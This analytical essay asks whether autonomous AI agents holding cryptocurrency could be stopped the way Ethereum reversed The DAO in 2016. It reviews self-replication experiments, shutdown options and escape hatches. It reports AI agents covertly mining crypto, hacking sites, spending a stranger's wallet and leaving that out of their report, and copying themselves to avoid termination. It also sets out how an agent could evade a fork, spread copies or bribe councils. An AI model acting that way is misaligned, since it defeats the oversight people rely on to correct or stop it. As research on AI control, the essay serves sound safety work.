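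Their definition and Hu and Rong's can give different results for the same agent. A program that copies itself from one ordinary cloud company to another could be self-sovereign even though each of its hosts can switch it off. A program on a blockchain that never copies itself or changes its methods could be very hard to stop and still not reach level 3.

### Truth Terminal, Freysa and Spore.fun

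The AI researcher Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on the social network X, as performance art. It asked the investor Marc Andreessen for money and received $50,000 in bitcoin. Supporters then launched a joke currency called GOAT, which many people held and whose total market value peaked at $1 billion. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) lists only $17,485 under the agent's own management at the end of November 2025. That would still pay for about two years of a model that costs a dollar an hour. Hu and Rong rate the agent's hardness as fairly low, because it reached everyone through its X account, which X could have suspended.

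The AI agent Freysa guarded a prize pool, and players tried to persuade it to pay them. According to Hu and Rong, nobody could override its decision about the money except by winning the argument. Freysa therefore had real power over one decision, under rules that its designers had set, but every player could try to override it through conversation. The DAO had no equivalent to this kind of override, because its code did not respond to persuasion.

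Spore.fun's agents keep their keys in trusted execution environments (TEEs) on Phala's network and trade on the Solana blockchain. Each agent starts by issuing its own token to raise money, and successful agents can create new agents. Hu and Rong call Spore.fun "near-maximally sovereign" because even the people who launch an agent cannot shut it down or access its keys.

Some Spore.fun agents have still died out under market pressure while others survived, according to a study cited in *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026). The study also found growing differences in behavior among the descendants. Qu and colleagues likewise regard Spore.fun as only partly self-sovereign. Most agents of this type earn income only by selling tokens, and a platform can end that income by changing its policy.

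| Agent | What it controlled | What it still depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | A social media account and money that admirers gave it | X, which could suspend the account; further gifts and interest in its coin |
| Freysa | Whether to pay out a prize pool | Its designers' rules; its own resistance to persuasion |
| Spore.fun's agents | Their keys, money and offspring | Phala's machines and their chips; Solana; buyers for their tokens |

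### Costanza

In 2026 Andrew Russell launched Costanza, an agent that gives money to charity, and said that no one could turn it off. AInauten's *Show HN* reproduces part of his announcement. He calls Costanza a language model agent that runs as a smart contract, which is true of its money and rules. The model itself, Hermes 4 70B, runs on other people's machines, and no machine belongs to the agent permanently. Each round works as follows:

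1. The contract offers a bounty for running the model once. Bidders compete in a reverse auction, which the lowest price wins, and put down a bond.
2. The winner runs the model inside a TEE that combines Intel's TDX technology with an Nvidia graphics processor.
3. The winner sends the model's answer to the contract, together with the attestation.
4. The contract checks the attestation, carries out the chosen action and pays the bounty.

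The model can choose to donate, invest, change referral commissions, or do nothing. AInauten, an AI news site, praised this short list of actions for limiting what an agent that always runs can do. The design also avoids having to pass a key from one sealed machine to the next, because the contract holds the money and any suitable machine can run the next round.

Costanza has at least five stop points, the most ordinary of which is a lack of money. If the treasury cannot pay a bounty that covers the cost of the computing, nobody has a financial reason to run the model. This stop is easy to undo. Hu and Fangting observe that an agent on a blockchain can go bankrupt without dying, since anyone can send it money decades later and restart it. That holds for Costanza's contract as long as the other layers still exist.

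Costanza also needs bidders. One willing person is enough, and that person could be a donor who runs the model at a loss. An opponent might therefore try to win every auction and then submit nothing. The winner who does this forfeits the bond, and the required bond rises by 10% a day. If the first bond is B, the bond on day *n* is B × 1.1ⁿ⁻¹, and stalling the agent for 30 days costs

B × (1.1³⁰ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 164 B

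With a first bond of $50, that comes to about $8,200, including nearly $800 for the last day. A week would cost 9.5 times the first bond, 60 days about 3,000 times, and 90 days about 53,000 times. All of the money goes into the agent's treasury, so an opponent who gives up after a month leaves Costanza richer.

The rising bond is a clever defense against this one attack, but it would probably deter some honest bidders. After 30 stalled days, an honest bidder would have to risk more than 17 times the first bond, and could lose it through a hardware fault.

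The other stop points are companies and a network, and none would have to pay a bond. The contract accepts answers only from an approved setup on Google Cloud. Google could stop offering that type of machine, or change its software so that the fingerprint no longer matches. Willing bidders would then have nowhere to run the model. The attestation also depends on Intel, whose signature shows that the chip is genuine. If Intel stopped vouching for these chips, the contract could not distinguish a real answer from a forged one.

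With any agent of this design, it is hard for a developer to give up control and still be able to replace a setup that fails. Anyone who can approve a new setup can also use that power to change the agent's model or instructions. But if nobody can approve one, the agent cannot outlast its original setup.

The contract is stored on Base, a layer-2 network that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council showed in April 2026 that people with the keys to a layer-2 network's core contracts may be able to move money from an address without its owner's signature. Anyone with similar powers over Base could take Costanza's treasury, even if Costanza's own contract doesn't allow it.

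Russell's claim is therefore fair if it means that the contract has no off switch and that a hostile bidder would pay heavily for a delay, but too strong if it means that nobody could stop the agent. Either Google or Intel could do so alone, perhaps by accident, by retiring a product. Much of Costanza's security comes from the fact that neither company has an obvious reason to act against a small charity program.

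### The harms that Marino and Juels foresee

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that these technologies give AI new ways to do damage, and they describe three dangers. In their running example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings however it sees fit, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme in a smart contract.

They call the first *autonomy*, meaning that nobody can easily stop or reverse what the agent does. A bank can cancel a fraudulent transfer, but the pyramid scheme would stay on the ledger and could keep taking victims' money after someone had shut down the agent that created it. Legal activity can also contribute to harm, as when an agent trades to pay for computers that it later uses in a cyberattack. Evaluators already treat the ability to acquire resources as a warning sign, and some tests of whether a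 model could copy itself include setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

Anonymity makes the agent hard to find. The ledger shows the address behind the pyramid scheme, but not who controls that address or whether it is a person or a program. Investigators might not be able to trace the scheme to its author, and researchers would struggle to count the schemes that come from AI.

*Automaticity* makes it easier to hire accomplices. Criminals have good reason not to trust each other to pay, but a contract can hold the money and release it once someone has met its conditions. Allen and colleagues, whose survey Juels co-edited, describe how a language model could check that a crime took place. In their example, a contract offers a reward for vandalizing the Washington Monument. Before the act, the culprit records an encrypted note on the ledger saying that they will attach a red balloon. Afterwards they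 reveal the note, a language model checks whether news reports mention a red balloon, and the contract pays if they do.

This scheme could be stopped at the outside service that the contract needs to run the model and report the answer. The service could refuse suspicious requests, but it would need to see the contract's code as well, because a question about a red balloon looks harmless by itself. Criminals could also set up a service that doesn't screen requests.

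Marino and Juels support their case with real incidents, all milder than the pyramid scheme. An agent called Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. Researchers at Alibaba found that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. An attacker fed commands to AIXBT, an agent that gives investment advice, and got it to send about $100,000 in ether. The tip and the theft were costly because the payments could not be reversed. All three incidents could have happened with agents that someone was able to switch off.

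Marino and Juels's account of blockchains is too absolute in places. They write that accounts generally cannot be frozen, but acknowledge that companies such as Circle and Tether can freeze the dollar tokens they issue. Within about an hour of the start of the October 2026 theft from Binance, the two companies had frozen about $1.8 billion. Circle could therefore stop an agent that keeps its savings in USDC by freezing them. An agent that holds ether or bitcoin instead is exposed to changes in their price, so it can be less sure of paying next month's bills. Marino and Juels also cite a rollback on Ethereum as evidence that transactions are not always final. If they mean the DAO fork, it moved money without reversing any transactions.

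They conclude that researchers should test agents for these abilities before release and work on defenses, including spending limits and kill switches.

### What observers found in 2026

The study by Yu and colleagues is the most detailed look at agents in actual use. All three authors have ties to the investment firm Pantera Capital or the blockchain company Ava Labs, which makes the study's unflattering results more persuasive. They began with more than 1,900 cryptocurrency projects that advertised AI and picked ten investment agents to represent different types. Of these, only three actively traded with pooled funds, two put money into passive savings strategies, and five gave advice or simulated trades.

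Yu and colleagues could not establish whether software or a person had started a given transaction, even for the four agents whose addresses were public. The ledger records which key signed, and a developer who holds the key can sign by hand and credit the AI. An attestation can supply the missing evidence, but few projects offer anything comparable to Costanza's, which is meant to show that an approved program produced each decision.

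Contributors to ElizaOS, a widely used open-source framework and the one behind Spore.fun, told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. More than 17,000 agents had launched on a rival platform, Virtuals Protocol, by September 2025, but its team said most made only basic calls to outside services. These interviews were about the models of 2025, and newer ones may be able to do more with the same tools.

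Many of these agents had sold tokens to the public, and most buyers lost money. Yu and colleagues examined 11 projects with 925,323 token-holding wallets. In early 2026 the projects' treasuries were ahead by $34.3 million, but the holders had lost a total of $191.7 million, and the tokens had fallen by 93% on average from their peaks. This matters for sovereignty because many agents raised the money to run by selling tokens. The treasury of ai16z, the best known of them, fell from a peak of almost $23 million to $138,957 in November 2025.

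Other surveys from 2026 have similar findings. Allen and colleagues concluded in August that AI and cryptocurrency were still in the very early stages of meaningful integration. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) sorts existing work by how independently agents act and how people can check on them. Many projects analyze data or trade within limits set by a person. Agents that support themselves with income they earn on a blockchain are among the rarest. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which maps what agents do on blockchains, notes that developers lack secure places to test agents before the agents handle real money.

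*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) quotes the launch statistics of Agent.market, a marketplace for agents, which reported 69,000 autonomous bots, 165 million transactions and $50 million in USDC in April 2026. That averages about 30 cents per transaction and $725 per bot. The figures suggest that programs make many tiny payments, but they do not show how many of the bots could keep operating without their owners. All of the money was in USDC, which Circle can freeze.

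Conway Research makes the boldest claims. It advertises its open-source project, Automaton, as an AI that earns its own living, improves itself and copies itself without needing a human, under the slogan "If it cannot pay, it stops existing". COAI Research's *Position* treats the project as a warning about people gradually losing power to machines. The advertisement describes something like Qu and colleagues' level 4, but publishing code with those aims is much easier than running an agent that achieves them. A public record of an agent's income, costs and copies over many months would be a convincing test.

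Some of the most striking agents in the literature are openly fictional. Hu and Fangting wrote an imaginary Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that would require every agent to have a human owner and an heir. They also imagined attacks on it, ending with an agent that invents a human owner and inherits itself. Hu and Long built a website where people draft instructions for an agent that would act for them after they die. Visitors can rehearse with a simulation, but the site does not activate any agents.

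Both papers also make factual claims about the present, including that nobody can stop the agents on Spore.fun. Botao Amber Hu co-wrote both, as well as *Sovereign Agents* and the study of Spore.fun that they cite, so that claim rests largely on one researcher's work. The extinctions he recorded show how much the agents still needed people to buy their tokens.

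## Which conditions of the DAO fork hold for an AI agent

Six conditions made the hard fork of July 2016 possible. The attacker had to wait weeks before spending the ether. All of it was on one ledger, in accounts that the developers could list completely. The loss was large enough to worry most of Ethereum's users, and fairly few developers, mining pools and exchanges were needed to carry out the fork. The program that held the money could neither change its behavior nor argue its case.

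Whether these conditions hold for an AI agent depends on where its money and its language model are. A *contract-bound agent*, such as Costanza, keeps all its money in one contract on one blockchain and can act only through that contract. A *multi-chain agent* rents servers from several companies and holds money on several blockchains. A *copied agent* runs on machines outside its developer's control, because the agent or somebody else has copied onto them its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

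| Condition in 2016 | Contract-bound agent | Multi-chain agent | Copied agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of enforced delay | Only if its contract imposes one | No | No |
| Everything at stake on one ledger | Yes for the money, no for the model | No | No |
| Complete list of accounts | Yes | Partly for the money, no for the servers | No |
| Loss large enough to move most participants | Not at present | Not at present | Possibly, but few of the victims would run a blockchain |
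| Few enough parties to coordinate | Yes | Sometimes, but several kinds of company must act together | Only while the copies stay in known data centers |
| Target unable to adapt or argue | Partly | No | No |

### One ledger and a complete list

A fork could take a contract-bound agent's money just as it took The DAO's. The ledger shows the contract and every address it has paid, so developers could compile a list like the one of 116 accounts in 2016. The fork would not affect the language model, which runs elsewhere, but the contract could no longer pay anyone to run it. If a minority kept the old ledger, though, the copy of the contract there would still have its money, and the agent could keep working there as long as somebody accepted the old ledger's coins as payment.

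If an agent holds money on several blockchains, each network has to act separately to seize it. Suppose the agent spreads its money equally over five networks, and the people who run each one have an independent 60% chance of agreeing to seize it. The chance that all five agree is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The agent would lose three fifths of its money on average, but it could keep paying for servers if even one network refused. In the Binance theft of October 2026, Arbitrum was the only one of ten networks to take coins back.

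Investigators can often catch human thieves at exchanges, where stolen coins are traded for ordinary money. Marino and Juels call exchanges points of control, although thieves can look for ones that do not check their customers. An agent may not need an exchange. Qu and colleagues note that some sellers of cloud computing and model access already accept cryptocurrency, so an agent could use its coins to pay for the services it needs to keep running.

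The DAO's balance was on a public ledger, so anyone could watch it fall in June 2016, and Buterin knew about the attack the same afternoon. No such ledger records which servers an AI agent is using. In September 2026, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had broken into Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico, and that nobody had disclosed the break-ins. The agents may still have been active in the preceding weeks, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026).

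A crisis exercise by RAND, an American research organization, assumed a similar delay. The exercise, described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, had participants play a US National Security Council committee during a global cyberattack. They learned only about a week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. RAND chose that interval for the scenario, so it is not a measurement. But the participants found that they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response.

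### Who would want to act, and who would have to

The DAO held about 15% of all ether. To put the same share at risk today, an agent would need to hold about 18 million ether, worth about $28 billion at early December 2026 prices. The agent Truth Terminal held $17,485. Owners of the Parity wallets had half a percent of all ether at stake and did not get a fork, so no current agent is likely to hold enough to provoke one.

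An agent might provoke a fork through harm outside the blockchain, for example by paying for attacks on hospitals. But in 2016, many of the people who wanted their money back ran Ethereum's software or knew people who did. Most hospital patients don't run nodes, so they would have to persuade the people who do, or get a government to pressure them.

Many agents may never do enough damage to prompt a fork. *The Closing Window* (2026), an analysis of how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, predicts that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm. An agent that sends spam or runs small frauds could survive for years because nobody thinks stopping it is worth a fork. Qu and colleagues warn against concluding that rare agents are unimportant, since early computer viruses were rare too.

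Stopping an agent on one network requires about as many people to cooperate as in 2016, and far fewer on networks such as Sui or Arbitrum. Stopping a multi-chain agent involves different kinds of company, such as model providers and cloud companies. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists places where someone could intervene in a running agent and finds that an effective stop may require action at several of them at once. If the model's provider stops answering the agent's requests, the agent gets no new instructions from the model, but other systems may still carry out orders the agent has already sent. For example, a trading agent that loses its model at noon can still buy shares at 12:05 through an earlier order. If a cloud company shuts down the server instead, somebody can restart the program elsewhere.

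Coordinating these companies may be no harder than coordinating Ethereum. A cloud provider, a model provider and two issuers of dollar tokens are four parties with offices and lawyers, and a court can give them orders, whereas Ethereum has thousands of anonymous node operators. Coordination gets harder when the agent uses networks of independent machine owners, because any owner who drops out can be replaced. Hu and Rong observe that a change to such a network can affect every agent that runs on it, so stopping one agent may disrupt many harmless ones.

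### A target that can read the news

The DAO's attacker adapted, but the seven-day wait for a new split kept the ether in the listed accounts until the fork.

A contract can restrict an AI agent in the same way. Costanza's model can choose from only a few actions, so it cannot send its treasury to a new address in response to a planned fork. It might still give the money away before the fork if its contract allowed large enough donations.

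A multi-chain agent could read the announcement of a fork and move its money before the chosen block. Public debate gave the 2016 fork much of whatever legitimacy it had, but a similar debate would also warn an agent that was following it. The people who wanted to stop the agent would have to act secretly, or too fast to consult anyone, as Arbitrum's Security Council did. They would then lack the consent that supporters of the DAO fork relied on.

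### What experiments show about self-copying

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on 86 tasks that a system would have to master to spread on its own. The tasks covered obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing a model on new machines and keeping it there. The researchers concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the steps involved and were improving rapidly.

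A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They instructed an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software there, and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The rates below exclude attempts in which the model refused the task.

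| Model | Successful attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The Qwen models copied their own weights, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they copied Qwen's. The Claude and GPT results therefore measure skill at installing a model on someone else's machine, not the ability to escape from Anthropic or OpenAI.

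In one run, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a server in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened. But the researchers had given each server one easily exploited weakness and no defenses, and had chosen which server each copy would attack next. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, success rates were 19% for the first step, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If the steps are independent, about one attempt in a thousand would complete all three. The run from Canada to India shows that a chain is possible, but is weak evidence of how often one would succeed.

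All of these models need expensive graphics processors, whose owners are likely to notice an intruder. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) concludes that current large models are so big that anyone could easily detect their covert spread, although better hardware and algorithms may change this. Its experiments mostly use very small models that researchers can rebuild cheaply in each generation.

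Anthropic's researchers asked whether a model could do without data centers. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. The researchers also tested models on a simulated network of eight household devices. According to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026), GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials, while smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence. In another test, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran, though slowly.

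Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. Small models also did better when earlier copies left them notes. Their success rate at setting up a new copy rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Gregory Kurtzer, the head of the software company CIQ, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the target machines required no password. He is right that the experiment does not show that such a program could spread through real homes today. But Zhou and Freeman claimed less than that, and Air and colleagues had already shown that models can break into weakly protected servers. Neither team tested small models against devices with working defenses.

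Both teams measured what models can do on request, not whether they would copy themselves unasked. Air and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the tested models, which had access to a cluster of computers, tried to copy themselves without being asked when under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a related setup to test whether the threat of termination leads agents to copy themselves. In this setup, an automated process regularly shuts down an agent's services to reclaim resources.

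### Earning a living, or doing without one

There is less evidence that agents can support themselves by honest work. Qu and colleagues admit that the difficulty of earning money this way may delay self-funding agents, but argue that an agent needs only one profitable niche and enough savings to get through bad months.

An agent might also take the funds it needs from someone else. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) says that an OpenAI model without the funds for a coding task spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Test coins normally have no market value, so the stranger probably lost little.

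An agent copied onto hijacked machines hardly needs money, because the machines' owners pay for the electricity. It does not have to meet the break-even condition that Qu and colleagues set for an agent that rents its servers. An override that takes away funds, as the DAO fork did, would therefore leave it running.

### Thirty-three days

Ethereum's users carried out the fork 33 days after the attack. The table compares their progress with the spread of a copied agent and of a thief's money. It assumes that the number of copies doubles every three days, since Zhou and Freeman estimate a doubling time of "days" for small models on household devices. The last column uses the Binance thieves' pace of one new wallet every 25 seconds.

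| Day | Ethereum in 2016 | Copies of the agent | Wallet changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attack begins | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | Geth's developers release the freeze | 5 | 24,000 |
| 11 | The Foundation advises miners to vote against it | 13 | 38,000 |
| 28 | The Foundation announces the vote on a fork | 645 | 97,000 |
| 33 | The fork takes effect | 2,048 | 114,000 |

The number of copies depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. After 33 days there would be about 100 copies if the number doubled every five days, and about 93,000 if it doubled every two days. Air and colleagues' run was much faster, at one copy every 54 minutes. At that speed, a chain in which each copy made only one more would have 885 links after 33 days, but only if every attempt succeeded and suitable servers never ran out.

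People would also be removing copies during that time, so the takedown rate in Qu and colleagues' condition matters as much as the doubling time. A population that doubles every three days grows by 26% a day, so defenders who remove 21% of the copies each day keep the number constant. If they remove 30%, the number halves about every five and a half days. Defenders therefore have to find a large share of the copies every day, but not all of them at once.

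Ethereum could have responded faster than the 33 days it took in 2016, but the attacker's waiting period left people time to debate. Arbitrum's council took four hours to respond in October 2026, and an agent would have changed wallets 576 times in that period. In the same four hours, the number of copies of an agent that doubles every three days would grow by only 4%. An agent can therefore move its money out of reach within hours, while its copies take days or weeks to become numerous. Early discovery matters most for stopping the copies, but nobody can count on it when the first infected machines belong to people who don't know about the infection.

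### Stopping a system that has already spread

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists the conditions for an off switch to work. People must notice the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and be able to interrupt those parts without causing something worse. The DAO attack met all these conditions. Anyone could see the attack, the money was in known contracts, and emptying those contracts did not shut down any hospital or power station.

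According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI system in data centers is relatively simple because authorities can go to the building. In an optimistic case, they can trace the system's internet addresses to a few data centers. If it has spread to personal computers, it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down. The paper suggests research into measures such as turning off parts of the power grid, disabling electronics over a wide area with electromagnetic weapons, or using cyber weapons that reach most computers.

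In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme options: setting off a nuclear explosion at high altitude so that its electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground, shutting down the global internet, and using specialized AI against the rogue system. According to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found none of them reliable and all of them likely to do great damage to everyone else. He chose measures that could in principle work quickly and without other countries' agreement. The DAO fork was slow and needed wide agreement, but it didn't change ordinary users' balances.

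*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) discusses two forms the specialized AI could take. A "hunter/killer" program would search for the rogue system and delete it, but it would probably need as much freedom as the system it hunted, so its makers might lose control of it too. "Digital vermin" would fill computers and compete with the rogue system for processing power, though Vermeer himself was unsure that they could compete well enough.

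A further difficulty with all of these plans is that nobody could check that the last copy of an AI system was gone, whereas after the 2016 fork anyone could check that the 116 accounts were empty. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a surviving system would probably stay hidden, while people would be strongly tempted to turn the power or the internet back on.

Intervening is much easier before a model's weights spread. *The Closing Window* suggests that authorities might still stop further copying of a dangerous model if only a limited group has it. Once thousands of people have downloaded the model, preventing its use could be practically impossible if it is small enough to run on computers that nobody monitors.

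Governments and companies might then settle for isolating an agent. Hu and Fangting, who compare ownerless agents to feral animals, expect "quarantine rather than culling". Websites would stop listing the agent, issuers would freeze its dollar tokens, and data services would refuse its requests. Much the same happened to Tornado Cash. Quarantine would work well against an agent that needs customers but poorly against one that runs on hijacked machines.

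### When the agent has a stake in the vote

Unlike The DAO, an AI agent with money could take part in a vote on its own future. Marino and Juels write that such agents already participate in decentralized autonomous organizations, whose members vote with tokens.

Buying the result of a vote like the one in 2016 would be expensive. Another 3.4 million ether on the "no" side would have reversed it, which would have cost about $5.4 billion at the price in early December 2026. Truth Terminal's funds would have bought 11 ether. Votes on smaller networks are cheaper to buy. A proposal to Arbitrum's token holders needs about 150 million ARB in votes to count. The 74.6 million ARB that the Security Council secured in October were part of a total worth about $30 million, so 150 million ARB were worth at most about $60 million. A buyer would push up the price, and other holders could vote the other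 way, but an agent with tens of millions of dollars could have real influence there.

An agent could also try to persuade people. Truth Terminal obtained $50,000 by asking for it. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a service through which agents can already hire people for tasks in the physical world, and an agent could also hire people to campaign. In Hu and Fangting's fiction, an agent inherits itself by paying people to pass identity checks for it. The same method would defeat a vote that counts people instead of coins. Anyone designing a vote on an agent's future would therefore have to choose between a method that favors rich agents and one that favors agents good at recruiting voters.

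The people who depend on an agent may matter more than any manipulation. In 2016 The DAO's investors wanted the fork because it returned their money. An agent's customers, the charities it supports and the holders of its tokens would lose from a fork against it. At the peak of GOAT's price, its holders had far more money at stake than Truth Terminal did, so they would have had a strong reason to defend the chatbot. Hu and Fangting expect some people to protect ownerless agents for their own sake, as Americans protect wild mustangs. If an agent ran a service that many people could not quickly replace, even people who feared the agent might vote to keep it.

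An agent would need the support of most of the network to prevent a fork, but it could survive one if just enough people kept the old ledger running and bought its coins. Ethereum Classic began with very few such people.

### Can people always withdraw the infrastructure?

Some people conclude from the DAO fork that no program is beyond human control. They argue that every agent needs chips, electricity and a network, all of which people own, and that in 2016 people changed even a ledger that its builders had advertised as free from interference. Hu and Rong, who write of "non-terminable" agents, concede part of this argument. They think many parties acting together might stop an agent that none could stop alone, and that an agent's need for funding and computing gives people leverage over it.

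Others hold that some agents will be impossible to terminate in practice. Qu and colleagues answer the first view by saying that control over clouds and platforms "affects prevalence, not existence", because an agent can spread its work over many providers and countries. Hu and Fangting cite The DAO as evidence, saying that halting a single contract took a disputed fork of the whole network. The fork took the contract's money without halting the contract, but they are right about the effort involved.

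The two sides partly mean different things when they say people "can" stop an agent. Governments could probably shut down much of the internet for a week, but nobody would do it to stop a charity program. So an agent may survive even though people have the power to stop it, because stopping it doesn't seem worth the disruption. The rest of the disagreement depends on facts that people can investigate.

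One condition is where the model's weights are stored. If they exist only in a few known data centers, their owners can delete them. Anyone can download an open-weight model again, so deleting copies does not eliminate the model. Deleting copies can still end a particular agent, which also consists of its keys, memory and money. A new copy of the model without those keys cannot spend the old agent's coins.

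Whether an AI agent can be stopped depends partly on how large a model has to be to survive on its own. If it needs a rack of expensive processors, *Self-Replicating Language Models* is right that its spread would be easy to notice. If it can run on a few television boxes, defenders would have millions of places to look. The outcome also depends on how fast defenders remove copies, whether the agent has to pay for its computing or can steal it, and how many people a shutdown would harm.

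On present evidence, people could stop the agents that operate on blockchains today. Costanza and the Spore.fun agents both depend on suppliers that could drop them, but nobody has had a strong enough reason to do so. Unstoppable agents are still a forecast, though the experiments of 2026 make them more plausible than they were a year earlier. The forecast would have much stronger support if a small model spread across defended devices and maintained its number of copies for weeks while people tried to remove it.

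## Ways to stop an agent that are agreed in advance

The DAO had no procedure for emergencies, so Ethereum's users improvised one in 33 days. People may have much less time to stop an AI agent, which is a reason to decide who can stop it, and how, before it starts running. Developers have since built or proposed several such arrangements. Each could fail when people need it or be used by someone who should not have access to it.

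### Escape hatches and pause functions

Five days after the attack began, Bill Marino, a lawyer and computer scientist at the blockchain research group IC3, argued in *Smart Contract Escape Hatches* (Hacking Distributed, 2016) that a contract should contain an *escape hatch*, a prepared way to change or cancel it. His reason was that programmers would keep making mistakes however carefully they tested their code. Ordinary law has had such remedies since the Roman Republic, where a buyer who had been sold bad fruit could undo the sale.

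The simplest escape hatch for The DAO would have been a pause function, here a stored yes-or-no value that splitDAO checked before doing anything else. A pause function halts part or all of a contract, and halting the part that pays out also freezes the money. When Buterin looked at The DAO's balance on the day of the attack, roughly 2.5 million of the 3.6 million stolen ether had already gone, so a pause at that moment would have saved about a million. It would also have prevented honest holders from splitting. Marino preferred a hatch that let people replace splitDAO with a corrected version.

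A pause function in Costanza's contract could have stopped the agent by blocking the bounties that pay for its model. This would not work on an agent that keeps its money in an ordinary wallet, because that agent can spend the money with its key, without going through a contract.

Marino suggested giving the switch to all the parties acting unanimously, or to a trusted authority such as Ethereum's founders. Unanimity was unworkable for a fund with more than 20,000 investors. Three weeks later, Hacking Distributed's *A Decentralized Escape Hatch for DAOs* (2016) objected to trusted keyholders because they could use the switch for their own profit, give in to threats, or have their keys stolen. Few people would volunteer for the job, since a court might blame them for failing to stop a contract that broke the law.

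### Delays before payments

The July post proposed holding every outgoing payment for a fixed time, such as 24 hours. During that time, an automatic check or a vote by the participants could cancel the payment. Once a payment had gone through, it would be final.

The automatic check would compare what went out with what came in. In the small version of The DAO with 100 ether, the attacker's three nested calls would have queued 30 ether for tokens worth 10, and the check would have cancelled the payments. But the people who wrote the contract usually write such checks too, and they tend to overlook the same mistakes in both. A check on totals also can't detect what a payment is for, so it would treat an AI agent's payment for a server the same way whether the server will send out newsletters or attack a hospital.

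Voters can catch what the check misses if enough of them take part in time. The post mentioned a quorum of 53% for The DAO. Turnout in the carbonvote of July 2016 was far lower, but fewer people held The DAO's tokens than held ether. A few hundred large holders could have reached 53%, but only if they had all been watching that day.

An agent that buys computing by the hour cannot wait a day for every payment, so its contract might delay only large ones. It would then need a daily cap on small payments, or the agent could split a large payment into many. Suppose the contract holds 50 ether, releases up to 1 ether a day immediately, and delays everything else by 24 hours. A hijacker takes 1 ether immediately and puts the other 49 in the queue. The owner loses 1 or 2 ether if she checks the queue every day, but all 50 if she goes away for the weekend.

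For AI agents, Marino and Juels also suggest wallets that need a person's signature. Such a wallet or a spending limit would probably have caught Lobstar Wilde's accidental tip. Neither affects what an agent does without spending money.

### Emergency councils and the choice of a threshold

An emergency council such as Arbitrum's can act at once if enough of its members sign. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires nine of twelve signatures and a public report afterwards explaining the action. Such a council can stop an agent in whatever way the council's powers allow, for example by freezing or taking the agent's money.

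The number of signatures is a compromise. If each member is reachable nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least *k* of the twelve is

P(at least k) = Σ C(12, i) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 12

| Signatures required | Chance of gathering them | Members who can block action by staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.9% | 6 |
| 9 | 97.4% | 4 |
| 10 | 88.9% | 3 |
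| 11 | 65.9% | 2 |
| 12 | 28.2% | 1 |

A lower threshold makes the council more dependable but easier to capture, since an attacker has to bribe, threaten or hack fewer people. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, by OpenZeppelin, a security company that held a seat on the council, valued the assets the council protected at more than $14 billion. An attacker could spend $1 billion on each of nine members and still make a profit.

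The higher the threshold for a council to act, the fewer members it takes to block it. The *Stages update* from L2BEAT, a research group that rates layer-2 networks, makes this point about Optimism, whose council needs 10 of its 13 members. Four of them can block a decision by doing nothing, and if all 13 had to sign, one would be enough. An AI agent with money could try to bribe members not to vote. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell whether a member who did not vote was opposed or unavailable. L2BEAT counts this as an advantage when it keeps a council from vetoing the token holders' decisions, but it would also make a bribe hard to prove.

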